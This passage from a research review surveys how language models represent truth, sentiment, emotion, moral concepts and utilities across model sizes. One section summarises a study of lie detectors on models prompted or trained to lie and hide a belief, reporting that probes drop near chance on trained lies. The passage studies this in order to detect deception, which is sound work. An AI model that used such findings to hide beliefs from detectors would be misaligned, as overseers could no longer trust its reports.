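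Steering worked better with specific directions than with the general one. In the 8B model, the specific directions raised the log-probability of correct answers relative to incorrect ones by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07. These effects, about 5 and 7 per cent in the odds, are far weaker than those in Marks and Tegmark's table. But the tasks differ, since Marks and Tegmark had the model label a statement in its prompt, whereas here the model had to favour the right answer to a factual question.

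### Detecting lies in models of up to a trillion parameters

*Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), from the AI Security Institute, covers the widest range of model sizes. It tests lie detectors on 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. The researchers prompted each model either to answer trivia questions honestly or to lie. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, so a stronger model's wider knowledge can't explain a better detection score.

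Two of the four detectors were probes. One read activations from the model's answer, and the other read them from its reply to the follow-up question "did you lie?". A third detector used the probabilities of yes and no on 50 unrelated questions, and the fourth was another language model that read the full transcript, including any written reasoning. All four did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between accuracy and a benchmark index of capability. The correlations used this index and not parameter count, so the result fits the view that overall quality matters more than size. Detecting a lie is a different task from marking a statement as true, because a lie depends on how the model uses the information it has.

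The improvement did not carry over to lies that came from training. Cooney and colleagues trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief about the user's gender, and checked that the models' written reasoning showed the hidden belief. They scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on lies and on honest answers. The median for the probe on the model's answers fell from 0.85 on prompted lies to 0.52 on trained ones, close to chance. The "did you lie?" probe fell from 0.81 to 0.65. The detector that read the transcript still scored 0.82, but it had an advantage because the researchers had selected examples in which the reasoning revealed the belief. All 13 models had 27 billion parameters, so nobody yet knows whether such lies become easier or harder to detect in larger models.

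## How large must a model be to represent sentiment?

A model with fewer than 100 million parameters can represent sentiment along a single direction and use that direction when generating text. Models a hundred times larger separate positive reviews from negative ones only slightly better. Sentiment is therefore a useful baseline for other value concepts, but it may be unusually easy to represent, because positive and negative texts tend to use different words.

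### The sentiment neuron

The first clear evidence predates today's language models. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) trained a network to predict the next byte (roughly the next character) of 82 million Amazon product reviews. It was a recurrent network, an older design that reads text in order and keeps a running summary, in this case a list of 4,096 numbers called units. The network had about 82 million parameters. Its training data did not label which reviews were favourable.

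The researchers then trained a logistic regression to classify texts from the units, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero. When they inspected the weights, they found one unit that tracked sentiment. A cut-off on that unit correctly classified 92.30 per cent of IMDB film reviews. Using all 4,096 units raised this only to 92.88 per cent.

They also fixed the unit's value while the network generated text. At +1 the network produced praise, such as "Best hammock ever!", and at −1 it produced complaints, such as "A waste of time and money." The control was imperfect, since some negative reviews still contained a positive sentence.

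### A sentiment direction in general models

Radford and colleagues chose product reviews because they wanted a good representation of sentiment, so their result left open whether training on general text would produce one too. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (2023), Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found a sentiment direction in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 85 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Their later version, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (2024), added Gemma, Qwen and StableLM models with about 2 to 3 billion. The direction in these models generally involves many units, unlike the single sentiment neuron that Radford and colleagues found in 2017.

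To find the sentiment direction, they filled the template "I thought this movie was [adjective], I [verb]ed it" with positive or negative words and took the activations at the adjective. Thirty positive and thirty negative adjectives were enough. They computed the direction in five ways, including a difference in means, logistic regression and k-means, which sorts the activations into two clusters without using labels. Another method, distributed alignment search, looks for the direction that most changes the model's output when the activations' values along it are swapped between a positive and a negative sentence.

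In the first layer of GPT-2 small, which has 85 million parameters, the cosines between the five directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the methods all approximate one direction. The directions were less similar in some of the models they added later. The lowest cosine was 0.46 in Gemma-2B and 0.30 in StableLM-3B, so the conclusion is best supported for GPT-2 and Pythia.

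Even GPT-2 small handled simple negation. In "You never fail. Don't doubt it", the words "fail" and "doubt" scored as negative in the first layers and as positive a few layers later. Across 27 such examples, the score on the k-means direction changed sign 96 per cent of the time.

The next experiment tested whether a model needs the direction to judge sentiment. It used Pythia-2.8B and the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of one-sentence film reviews with human ratings. The researchers kept only reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly, so accuracy started at 100 per cent. They then ablated the direction at every token and layer by replacing each activation's position along it with the average position. Accuracy fell to 62 per cent, where guessing would give 50, so the model lost 76 per cent of its above-chance accuracy. Ablating random directions changed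 accuracy by less than one per cent. On the longer IMDB reviews, ablating the sentiment direction reduced accuracy from 100 to 57 per cent.

### Sentiment at the commas

When the researchers ablated the direction only at commas, accuracy fell to 82 per cent, a drop almost half as large as when they ablated it everywhere. A comma has no sentiment of its own, so the model must have stored the sentiment of earlier words there.

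A further experiment used short stories in which one character loves parties and another hates them. Both receive an invitation to a gala, and the model has to complete "Jack feels very" with "excited" or "nervous". Swapping the "loves" and "hates" information reduced the model's preference for the right word by 38 per cent when done only at the phrases, 37 per cent when done only at the punctuation, and 75 per cent when done at both. The punctuation mattered more when irrelevant text followed each character's description. With 22 tokens of such text, the full stops had 1.15 times the effect of the phrases.

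Pythia-2.8B, which has about 33 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, was the smallest model that could do this task. The smaller models had a sentiment direction, but the task also requires tracking who feels what.

### What larger models add

In *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too*, Di Palma, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) compared three sizes of Llama 3 by training probes on their activations and by asking each model directly for its judgement. The film reviews in the table come from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the emotion task has six categories: joy, sadness, anger, fear, love and surprise.

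| Model | Reviews, best probe | Reviews, model's answer | Emotions, best probe | Emotions, model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 94.5% | 72.1% | 78.8% | 21.4% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 95.9% | 77.6% | 82.2% | 37.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.1% | 93.4% | 86.9% | 44.6% |

On reviews, the probe gained less than 2 points between 1B and 8B, while the model's own answers gained 21 points. The smallest model already held nearly all the information but often did not use it in its answers.

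Much of the emotion probes' apparently larger gain with size could come from the larger models' width. The best emotion probes read the first layers and joined the mean, maximum and minimum across each text's tokens. That gave the probe 6,144 numbers per text for the 1B model and 12,288 for the 8B model, with only 6,000 training texts. When a linear probe read just the last token, its best accuracy was 68.3 per cent at 1B, 69.4 at 3B and 68.9 at 8B. The evidence for a gain is also weaker because each figure is the best test score among many layers, twelve classifiers and six ways of combining tokens.

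Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, also found that the gap between probes and answers narrowed as models grew, using Reddit comments sorted into six emotions and a neutral class. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-8B, probe accuracy rose from 71.7 to 80.6 per cent, and the accuracy of the models' own answers rose from 51.0 to 78.7 per cent. A larger Qwen model wrote the labels, so some of the rise may reflect closer agreement between models of the same family. With the same labels, probe accuracy on Llama models rose only from 74.0 per cent at 1B to 77.2 per cent at 8B.

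Larger models may also draw finer distinctions between emotions. *Emergence of Hierarchical Emotion Organization in Large Language Models* (2025) added the words "The emotion in this sentence is" to 5,000 descriptions of situations, then used each model's next-word probabilities to build a tree that groups related emotions. The trees became more complex from Llama 3.1 8B to 70B to 405B, and GPT-2 had no meaningful tree. But this method measures output, and Di Palma and colleagues found that output can improve a great deal while the underlying representation barely changes.

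Irony and mixed feelings would be a harder test, because an ironic sentence means something different from what its words say, and mixed feelings are positive and negative at once. None of these studies compares how models of different sizes represent them. The party stories come closest to testing mixed feelings, but they give opposite feelings to two people rather than both feelings to one person.

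### Emotion concepts in Claude and Gemma

Anthropic researchers carried out the most detailed study of emotion in a commercial model. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average for all emotions. They then removed directions that were prominent in neutral text. The result was one direction per emotion. The main axis of variation among the 171 directions correlated at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant each emotion is, and the second correlated at 0.66 with ratings of arousal, or intensity. (The ratings covered 45 of the emotions.)

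These directions respond to more than emotional words. In one test, a user feels great, has just taken either 1,000 or 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, and asks for more. The two messages are otherwise identical. Early layers showed no systematic difference between them, but in later layers the "terrified" direction was much more active for the dangerous dose. The model could only respond this way by using knowledge about the drug. The directions also affected what Claude chose. For example, adding the "blissful" direction to the activations for an activity made Claude prefer it more, while adding "hostile" had the opposite effect. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that none of this implies that the model feels anything.

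Since they studied one model, they couldn't say how any of this depends on size. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, applied the same method to three sizes of Gemma 2. These are the results for the base models:

| Model | Correlation with pleasantness | Correlation with arousal | Variance on the main axis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71 | 0.50 | 31.6% |
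| Gemma 2 9B | 0.72 | 0.58 | 29.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 26.7% |

The correlation with pleasantness hardly changes. The rise for arousal is sensitive to the choice of layer, since reading the 2B model one layer later gives 0.66 instead of 0.50. The clearest change, in the last column, is that the main axis accounts for less of the variance in larger models, which spread the differences between emotions over more directions. Hollowell had predicted the opposite. The emotions didn't become easier to tell apart, as a simple classifier picked the right one out of 171 about equally well at every size.

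The arrangement of the emotions was also nearly the same at 2B and 27B. Hollowell fitted a rotation and a single rescaling to four fifths of the emotions, then used them to map the rest from the smaller model to the larger. Each mapped emotion was closest to its own counterpart. In LLaMA-2, by contrast, the representation of truth appeared to reorganise between 7B and 70B.

There are two reasons to treat this contrast with caution. Google trained the 2B and 9B models to imitate a larger model's predictions, so they may have learned an arrangement from it that they would not have learned alone. Much of the arrangement is also present in the vocabulary. Hollowell built emotion directions from the embedding table, which holds one fixed list of numbers per token, and these correlated with pleasantness at about 0.5 before any of the model's layers were run. In a version of the matching test that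 used different story topics for the two models, a baseline that only counted words found the right emotion 88 per cent of the time.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found that adding emotion directions also changed the output of still smaller models. This happened at every size tested, from 124 million to 3 billion parameters, although the structure of the emotions differed from that in frontier models.

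### What a single direction leaves out

A good sentiment direction can miss most of the difference between a particular positive text and its negative counterpart. Du, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models*, described 221 events, such as a restaurant changing a reservation time, each with a good and a bad outcome. They wrote each version in four tones and for four kinds of reader, then subtracted the negative text's activation from the positive text's.

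In Llama, Mistral and Gemma, the average difference pointed almost the same way whatever the tone or reader, with cosines of 0.95 to 0.98. But this shared direction accounted for only 17 to 30 per cent of the squared length of an individual difference. The rest depended partly on tone and reader. In Llama, adding the tone-related part changed the tone of the output while keeping the requested sentiment 98.7 per cent of the time. Du and colleagues did not compare models of different sizes, so it is unclear whether this extra structure grows with size. If it does, a probe that only separates positive from negative would not detect the growth.

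### Do reviews make sentiment too easy?

Reviewers usually state their verdict, often in words such as "great" or "boring", and a model may be able to classify a review from little more than those words. Radford and colleagues' comparisons support this objection. On IMDB, a classifier that used only short sequences of words scored 91.87 per cent, almost the same as the sentiment neuron. On Yelp business reviews, a similar classifier scored 95.64 per cent, slightly above the full network's 95.22. On a set of opinion phrases that were not reviews, the network had no clear advantage over earlier methods that also learned from unlabelled text.

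The lexical floor is lower for single sentences, which contain fewer telltale words. On sentences from the review site Rotten Tomatoes, Radford and colleagues reported 79.4 per cent accuracy for a classifier based on words and word pairs, and 86.9 for their own network. Di Palma and colleagues' best probes on the same collection scored 89.4 per cent for the 1B Llama model and 92.0 for the 8B. The test sets may not match exactly, but the 1B model was roughly 10 points above the floor, so sentiment in small models is not only a matter of vocabulary. The 8B model, with eight times as many parameters, scored less than 3 points higher.

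A model does not need to be trained specifically on reviews to learn to represent sentiment. GPT-2 was trained on general web text, and Tigges and colleagues scored words from this kind of text along the sentiment direction they found in the model. For the words with the most extreme scores in GPT-2 small, GPT-4's sentiment labels matched the scores up to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the method used to find the direction.

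The same problem with words arises outside reviews. In *The Pain Axis*, Tagliabue, Dung and Berg (2026) found a direction in 25 models that separates descriptions of pain from matched controls, and it worked about as well in the 2B models as in the 72B ones. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeated the test with averaged word vectors, which ignore word order and context, and got an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.88. The word vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71 on one of the two datasets), and the language models did better than they did on that comparison.

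Most of the sentiment tests contain words that reveal the answer, while the factual tests don't, so finding sentiment in very small models doesn't show that models learn values more easily than facts. The Tylenol messages can be compared more fairly with factual statements, because their emotional meaning depends on knowing what a number implies. Testing such messages on models of many sizes would show whether very small models still represent sentiment when the words don't reveal it.

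## Do larger models represent morality and wellbeing more clearly?

Larger models are better at telling which of two experiences is more pleasant. It is less clear whether they represent moral concepts better, because few studies probe several sizes of one model family, and those that do find no steady improvement. Judging whether an act is wrong is harder than judging the sentiment of a review, because the answer often depends on the circumstances. For example, a sentence about shooting at a paper target can share most of its words with one about shooting at a person, but only the second describes something wrong.

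### A moral direction in BERT

Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, were the first to report a "moral direction" in a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. They studied Google's BERT-large through SBERT, an extension that turns a whole sentence into one list of numbers. They put verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help" into questions like "Should I lie?", averaged each verb's lists over several phrasings, and ran principal component analysis on the averages. The first component, the direction along which the averages varied most, ran from bad acts to good ones and accounted for 25.64 per cent of the variation.

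A phrase's moral score is its position along this direction, rescaled so that "killing people" gets −1. A group of 29 students and another of 234 people recruited online answered similar questions with yes or no. BERT's scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the online group's.

| Phrase | BERT | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
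| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The score for "killing time" shows that the direction reflects more than the verb, and the direction picked the better act in 84.16 per cent of 966 pairs like the two gun sentences. But "helping old people" scored barely above zero, and "eating meat" scored the same as "stealing".

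The calculation used no moral labels, but the choice of verbs supplied some of the information that labels would have. Schramowski and colleagues chose verbs that earlier research had found to be clearly positive, neutral or negative. When they drew verbs at random, the first component accounted for only 14.73 per cent of the variation on average, and its correlation with human answers was moderate at best.

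They also tried an older model, the Universal Sentence Encoder, and found no single clear direction. Its first two components accounted for 12.11 and 7.86 per cent of the variance. They took this contrast as a sign that better language models have better moral directions. The two models differ in design and training as well as size, so the comparison can't show which of these mattered. *Do Large GPT Models Discover Moral Dimensions in Language Representations?* (Fitz, 2023) later reported that fair and unfair sentences separate in an OpenAI model, but it tested only one model.

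### An apple or a Tide pod

The pairs of acts came from ETHICS, a benchmark by Hendrycks and colleagues with more than 130,000 examples covering justice, duties, virtues, commonsense morality and wellbeing. The wellbeing part, called the utilitarianism task, has about 23,000 pairs of experiences, and a model must say which one in each pair is more pleasant. One example is "I ate an apple since it looked tasty and sweet, but it was sour." The other sentence in the pair replaces the apple with "a Tide pod", a capsule of laundry detergent. Words like "tasty" and "sour" appear in both sentences, so a model has to represent something about detergent to pick the apple as more pleasant.

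Freire, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Latent Human Wellbeing in Language Model Embeddings*, tested how much of this information models hold without any training on the task. Their method has three steps:

1. Take one list of numbers per experience from the model's last layer.
2. Standardise the numbers, run principal component analysis, and keep the first few components.
3. Subtract one experience's component scores from the other's, and fit a logistic regression that predicts which is more pleasant.

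With one component, the direction comes from the unlabelled text, and the labels are used only to decide which end is pleasant and where to put the cut-off.

The first component of text-embedding-ada-002, an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, was right on 73.9 per cent of the test pairs. BERT-large scored 74.6 per cent after all its parameters were fine-tuned on the labelled training pairs. With about 5,000 test pairs, the 0.7-point gap is within sampling error. The best result for any model was 81.84 per cent, with 300 components, though 10 to 50 components were often nearly as good. GPT-4 has reached 88 per cent on ETHICS through prompting alone.

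The match with BERT is less remarkable than it looks, because BERT is an older model and 73.9 per cent was a high point among many combinations of model and prompt. Freire and colleagues also acknowledge that the dataset provides a kind of supervision. The experiences in it were written to differ in pleasantness, so pleasantness probably accounts for much of the variation among them. Schramowski and colleagues' hand-picked verbs had the same effect.

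### One component or 300

Freire and colleagues compared three or four models of different sizes in each of four families: Microsoft's DeBERTa, Sentence Transformers, OpenAI's GPT-3 embedding models and Cohere's. With 300 components, average accuracy never fell as size rose within a family. If size made no difference, the accuracies of three models would follow the order of their sizes about one time in six, and all four families would show this pattern less than one time in a thousand. With only the first component, larger DeBERTa models could do worse than smaller ones.

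These two results are compatible. Suppose that in a small model pleasantness has a variance of 4 and the topic of the text has a variance of 3, so the first principal component follows pleasantness. In a larger model, the variances might be 9 for pleasantness and 16 for topic. The first component would then follow topic, and a classifier that uses only that component would drop towards chance, even though pleasant and unpleasant experiences are further apart than in the small model. A classifier that uses two or more components would find the difference again.

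One-component accuracy may drop in a larger model only because something else now varies more, so the drop doesn't show that the model has lost its "goodness" direction. A rise in accuracy with 300 components doesn't show that pleasantness takes up many directions, because logistic regression still combines the 300 scores into one. But that one direction could combine separate cues, such as danger, disgust and expense, which together predict what people find pleasant. The evidence therefore supports the claim that larger models hold more linearly readable information about wellbeing, but not the stronger claim that a single, dominant direction for goodness becomes more prominent with size.

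Freire and colleagues think the trend with 300 components is more representative, because results with fewer components varied more from prompt to prompt. Fixing the number at 300 also removes one problem with comparing models of different widths, because the classifier then has the same number of adjustable weights for every model. The full list has 384 numbers in the smallest DeBERTa and 4,096 in the largest Cohere model.

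### Moral foundations from 7 to 70 billion parameters

Pleasantness is only one part of morality. Moral Foundations Theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity, with liberty added later. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the first five in seven base models and the post-trained version of each. They included two sizes of Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) and three of Qwen2.5 (7B, 14B and 32B), so this is one of the few studies with several sizes from the same family.

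They used about 200 short scenes for each foundation. In one scene for care, a girl laughs at another student who forgets her lines in a school play. Another set of scenes showed breaches of convention that aren't moral wrongs. Each foundation's direction is the difference in means between its scenes and the convention scenes. The convention scenes also describe odd or unwelcome behaviour, so the direction can't simply represent that something is amiss.

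Yu and colleagues used Reddit posts that human annotators had labelled by moral foundation. They scored each post along the direction and measured how far the scores of posts labelled with a foundation, such as care, were from those of non-moral posts. To do this, they took the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance one set of scores would have to move to match the other, and divided it by the spread within the sets. If the two sets have the same shape, the result equals the gap between their means in standard deviations.

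In the base models, this distance ranged from 0.16 to 0.71 at the best layer. Authority was the easiest foundation to separate and loyalty the hardest. The best base model was Qwen2.5-7B, one of the smallest, with an average of 0.59. That corresponds to an AUROC of 0.66, so a random moral post would outscore a random non-moral one about two times in three. The directions carry over from invented scenes to real posts, which is a demanding test, but an AUROC of 0.66 is modest agreement with human judgement, not the close alignment Yu and colleagues describe. Choosing the best layer by its score on these same posts also inflates the result somewhat.

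Larger models did not consistently separate moral and non-moral posts better. In Llama 3.1, size had little effect on separation but made the directions slightly more stable. Moral posts scored below non-moral ones in 33 per cent of layers in the 8B base model and 25 per cent in the 70B. Post-training made a much larger difference, reducing both figures to 4 per cent or less. In Qwen2.5, the larger models did worse. Separation in the 7B model grew steadily from the early layers to the last, with no reversals, while in the 14B and 32B models the directions often reversed in the middle layers and separated the posts less well at the end.

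The layer at which agreement with human labels peaks depends on how one measures agreement. In the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the raw distance between moral and non-moral posts was low to moderate up to layer 24 and rose sharply in the last four of 32 layers. But activation vectors also get longer in late layers, which increases every distance, so the comparisons between models use the rescaled measure.

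The relations between the five foundations were fairly similar across sizes. Loyalty and authority were close together in all 14 models, and sanctity stood apart from the rest in 12. The theory predicts a different grouping, with care near fairness, and sanctity near loyalty and authority. Reblitz-Richardson also found a similar arrangement in both OLMo-2 1B and 7B.

### Sparse features and steering

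A single direction can mix several ideas, so Yu and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to break the moral directions into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. For the post-trained Llama 3.1 8B, the dictionary has about 131,000 features, of which 64 are active at a time. For each moral foundation, they took the ten features whose directions were closest to the foundation's direction, found the web texts that activated each feature most, and had GPT-5.1 describe what the texts had in common. Human experts then checked the descriptions.

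The care direction in Llama split into features for physical suffering and for emotional distress, among others. In the two 8B Llama models, features matched moral directions best in the middle of the network, around layers 15 to 19. In Qwen2.5-7B, the match was high near the start, dropped, and rose again near the end. Some of the labels fit poorly, because a feature can be close to a moral direction without being about morality. One "authority" feature responded to job titles that contain the word "assistant", and one "fairness" feature responded to discussions of how strong the evidence in a study is.

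To steer the models, the researchers added a foundation's direction to the activation at the end of a questionnaire item, then calculated the model's expected rating from the probabilities it gave each option. The largest addition was 20 per cent of an activation's usual length. In 68 of the 70 combinations of model and foundation, the rating rose almost linearly with the size of the addition. Steering with the ten sparse features had a larger effect than steering with the full direction in 17 of 20 comparisons.

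The result of 68 out of 70 is weaker evidence than it sounds, because small pushes tend to produce nearly straight-line responses in any direction, and the researchers needed only one layer out of 28 or more to slope the right way. A second experiment, which used a direction running from authority to care, is more convincing. The researchers chose the layer using the moral questionnaire, then gave the models a different questionnaire on personal values. Pushing towards care should raise universalism (concern for all people) and benevolence (concern for people one knows), and lower tradition and conformity. Across six such measures, 64 of 84 effects had the predicted sign, but for political views only 4 of 14 did.

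The table compares the slopes from this experiment across base models of different sizes. Each slope is the change in rating per unit of push. The largest push used was a fifth of a unit, so the change it produces is a fifth of the figure shown.

| Base model | Universalism | Benevolence | Tradition | Conformity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.193 | +0.099 | −0.254 | −0.231 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | +0.014 | +0.078 | −0.126 | −0.070 |
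| Qwen2.5 7B | +0.912 | +0.982 | −0.914 | −1.085 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | +0.119 | +0.001 | −0.149 | −0.072 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | +0.577 | +0.657 | −0.478 | −0.197 |

The smallest model in each family responded most to a push at one layer, so these results don't suggest that moral directions gain influence with size. Larger models may still represent care and authority at least as clearly. They may hold the same information in several places, so that a push at one layer changes less.

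### Five kinds of ethics, and the problem of depth

In *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) trained probes on all five parts of ETHICS in six models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. In Llama-3.3-70B, probe accuracy reached 95 per cent for virtue and 84 per cent for utilitarianism. Xu and colleagues suggest that models encode character more readily than consequences. A simpler explanation is that the tasks differ in difficulty, since the virtue task involves judging a single trait and the utilitarianism task involves comparing two outcomes.

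Probes trained on one of the five parts of ETHICS often failed to transfer to the others, from the smallest model to the largest. For example, a probe trained on commonsense morality was close to chance on justice. This is evidence against a single good-or-bad direction underlying all five parts. However, follow-up tests showed that the probes partly relied on surface features of each part's template, so the failures may reflect a change of format as much as a change of moral concept.

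Xu and colleagues do report one difference between smaller and larger models. In the models of 4 to 7 billion parameters, accuracy levelled off by about layer 20, while in the 70B model it kept improving slowly until layer 60. They interpret this as a limit on what small models can represent. But the difference is small relative to the models' depth. The plateau begins about 63 per cent of the way through Mistral-7B, one of the smaller models, which has 32 layers, and about 75 per cent of the way through the 70B model, which has 80.

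The depth at which probes work best can also vary between models of about the same size. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, had models reason through moral problems in four steps, and trained probes to predict which ethical theories each step drew on. The probes worked best at layer 63 of 81 in Llama-3.3-70B and layer 17 of 81 in Qwen2.5-72B. As with truth, comparing models at one fixed depth could be misleading. Yu and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing the best layer for each model. That gives deeper models more chances at a high score, but the larger models still didn't score higher.

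### Answers improve more steadily

Models' answers to moral questions show a clearer trend. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, used the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from 233 countries and territories decided whom a self-driving car should spare. It measures how much each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people at risk, changes the choice. Takemoto put the same kinds of dilemma to 75 model configurations of 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters and calculated the distance D between each one's nine numbers and the human averages. With S for the number of parameters,

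D ∝ S^(−0.10).

Distance from the human averages scales as the number of parameters to the power −0.10, so a model with ten times as many parameters is about 21 per cent closer. Halving the distance takes about a thousand times as many parameters. Size accounts for half of the variation between models, and the trend remained after controlling for model family and release date. Models that reason at length before answering were even closer to the human averages, especially small models.

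This isn't direct evidence about representations, since Llama's answers about sentiment also improved far more with size than the probes did. Most of the models had also been post-trained. To settle the question, researchers would need to test both probes and answers on the same dilemmas, in several sizes of one model family.

### Tests that leave no room to improve

Some tests are so easy that model size can make little difference. On the pairs that differ only in a word such as "betrayed" or "greeted", Reblitz-Richardson's probes averaged about 95 per cent across all the layers of OLMo-2 1B after only 4,000 training steps, so a larger model could gain at most about 5 points.

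The same study includes pairs that leave more room for improvement. In one, a woman lies to her parents either to "protect" or to "humiliate" her younger brother, so the verdict depends on how the motive fits the act. Counting words gives 63 per cent on these pairs, and the 1B model's probes levelled off at about 77 per cent. Running such pairs on a whole family of models would test the effect of scale much better than the pairs in common use.

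Tests of models' answers can also have too low a ceiling to show improvement. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026) graded 13 models' explanations on the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral reasoning, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. Every model averaged between 5 and 6. Ministral 8B scored 5.17 and Llama 3.3 70B scored 5.22, so either moral reasoning hardly improves with size or the scale can't measure the improvement.

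### Whose judgements?

Every accuracy figure here measures agreement with particular people. For the utilitarianism task, English-speaking crowdworkers wrote and ranked experiences from the point of view of a typical person from the United States. Other workers then ranked them again, and the dataset excludes those that caused substantial disagreement. The remaining clear cases are good for measuring whether a model represents pleasantness at all. They are less useful for comparing large models, whose advantage might lie in unclear cases or in representing how views differ between countries, which a probe trained on American labels doesn't measure.

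Schramowski and colleagues compared BERT with students and with online participants, and where BERT appears to go wrong depends on which group is used. The students were evenly split on eating meat, while the online participants mostly approved. On having a gun for self-defence, the students mostly disapproved and the online participants were evenly split. BERT's score matched the students' exactly on guns and was closer to theirs on meat.

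Labels also reflect annotators' habits. *The Moral Gap of Large Language Models* (2025) used the same Reddit collection as Yu and colleagues, and measured how well models detect moral content with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed posts and false alarms. A BERT model trained on the collection's own labels scored 0.808, while Claude Sonnet 4, a far more capable model that was only prompted, scored 0.774. Claude found 93 per cent of the posts that annotators had marked as moral, but it also flagged 63 per cent of those they hadn't. When BERT's training data came from elsewhere, its score fell to 0.779, about level with Claude's. Most of BERT's lead therefore came from learning what these annotators counted as moral. Yu and colleagues kept only posts with a single, high-confidence label, which should reduce the problem, but the labels may still explain some of the gap between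 their models and a perfect score, and larger models would not close that part of it.

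## Do larger models represent how much they prefer one outcome to another?

More capable models choose more consistently between outcomes, and linear probes predict their choices better. But the main evidence comes from chat models ranked by their score on a knowledge test, so we can't tell from it whether consistency grows with size, knowledge or post-training. Models are less consistent on stricter tests, and in one careful experiment a model's preference for an outcome had no effect on how well it worked to bring that outcome about.

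The utility probes in this research are trained on the model's own choices, whereas the wellbeing probes of Freire and colleagues were trained on human rankings of experiences.

### From choices to utilities

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) collected 500 short descriptions of outcomes, ranging from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. The researchers showed 18 open and 5 proprietary models two outcomes at a time and asked which state of the world they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They asked each question with the outcomes in both orders, usually ten times, and used the share of answers for each outcome as the probability that the model prefers it.

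Five hundred outcomes form 124,750 pairs, too many to test, so an algorithm chose which pairs to use. It began with a random selection and estimated each outcome's utility. It then added pairs whose outcomes had similar estimated utilities and had appeared in few comparisons.

To turn choices into utilities, Mazeika and colleagues used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of an outcome as varying a little from one occasion to the next. Each outcome x has a mean utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), and the probability of choosing x over y is

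P(x over y) = Φ( (μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)) ).

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. Suppose x has a mean of 1.0, y has a mean of 0.2, and both have a variance of 0.5. The difference in means is 0.8 and the square root of the summed variances is 1, so the probability that the model prefers x to y is Φ(0.8), or about 0.79. If both variances were 2, the square root would be 2 and the probability would fall to Φ(0.4), or about 0.66. How decisive a model is depends on the variances as well as the means.

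The formula gives x a probability above one half exactly when x has the higher mean, so fitted utilities can never produce a cycle, such as preferring a kayak to a horse, a horse to $10, and $10 to a kayak. If a model's choices often form cycles, the utilities will fit them badly. Mazeika and colleagues therefore measure coherence by how accurately the fitted utilities predict held-out choices.

### What improves in more capable models

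More capable models had stronger preferences, meaning that they more often picked the same outcome regardless of the order in which the options appeared. Their choices also formed fewer cycles. Random choices would form a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes, but the largest models' choices did so in less than 1 per cent. The utilities fitted to more capable models also predicted held-out choices more accurately.

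The utilities of GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini also didn't depend much on wording. The rankings stayed similar across seven languages, different labels for the options, typing errors, and long stretches of unrelated computer code placed before the question.

The evidence about internal representation comes from linear probes. Mazeika and colleagues gave each model one outcome at a time and trained a probe to predict the mean and variance of that outcome's utility from the model's activations. As models became more capable, the probes' accuracy at predicting choices approached that of utilities fitted directly to the choices. They conclude that larger models contain representations of utility.

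That conclusion needs some caution, because a probe with more weights than there are outcomes can memorise a number for each one. The directly fitted utilities can only predict choices between outcomes that appeared in the training data. If the probes were also tested only on those outcomes, they could have done well without finding a direction that works for new ones. The probes are also trained on different utilities for each model. If a small model's erratic choices produce noisy utilities, its probe would score low even if its activations were as informative as a large model's. Reporting each model's best layer also favours deeper models, because they have more layers to choose from.

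### Coherence plotted against knowledge

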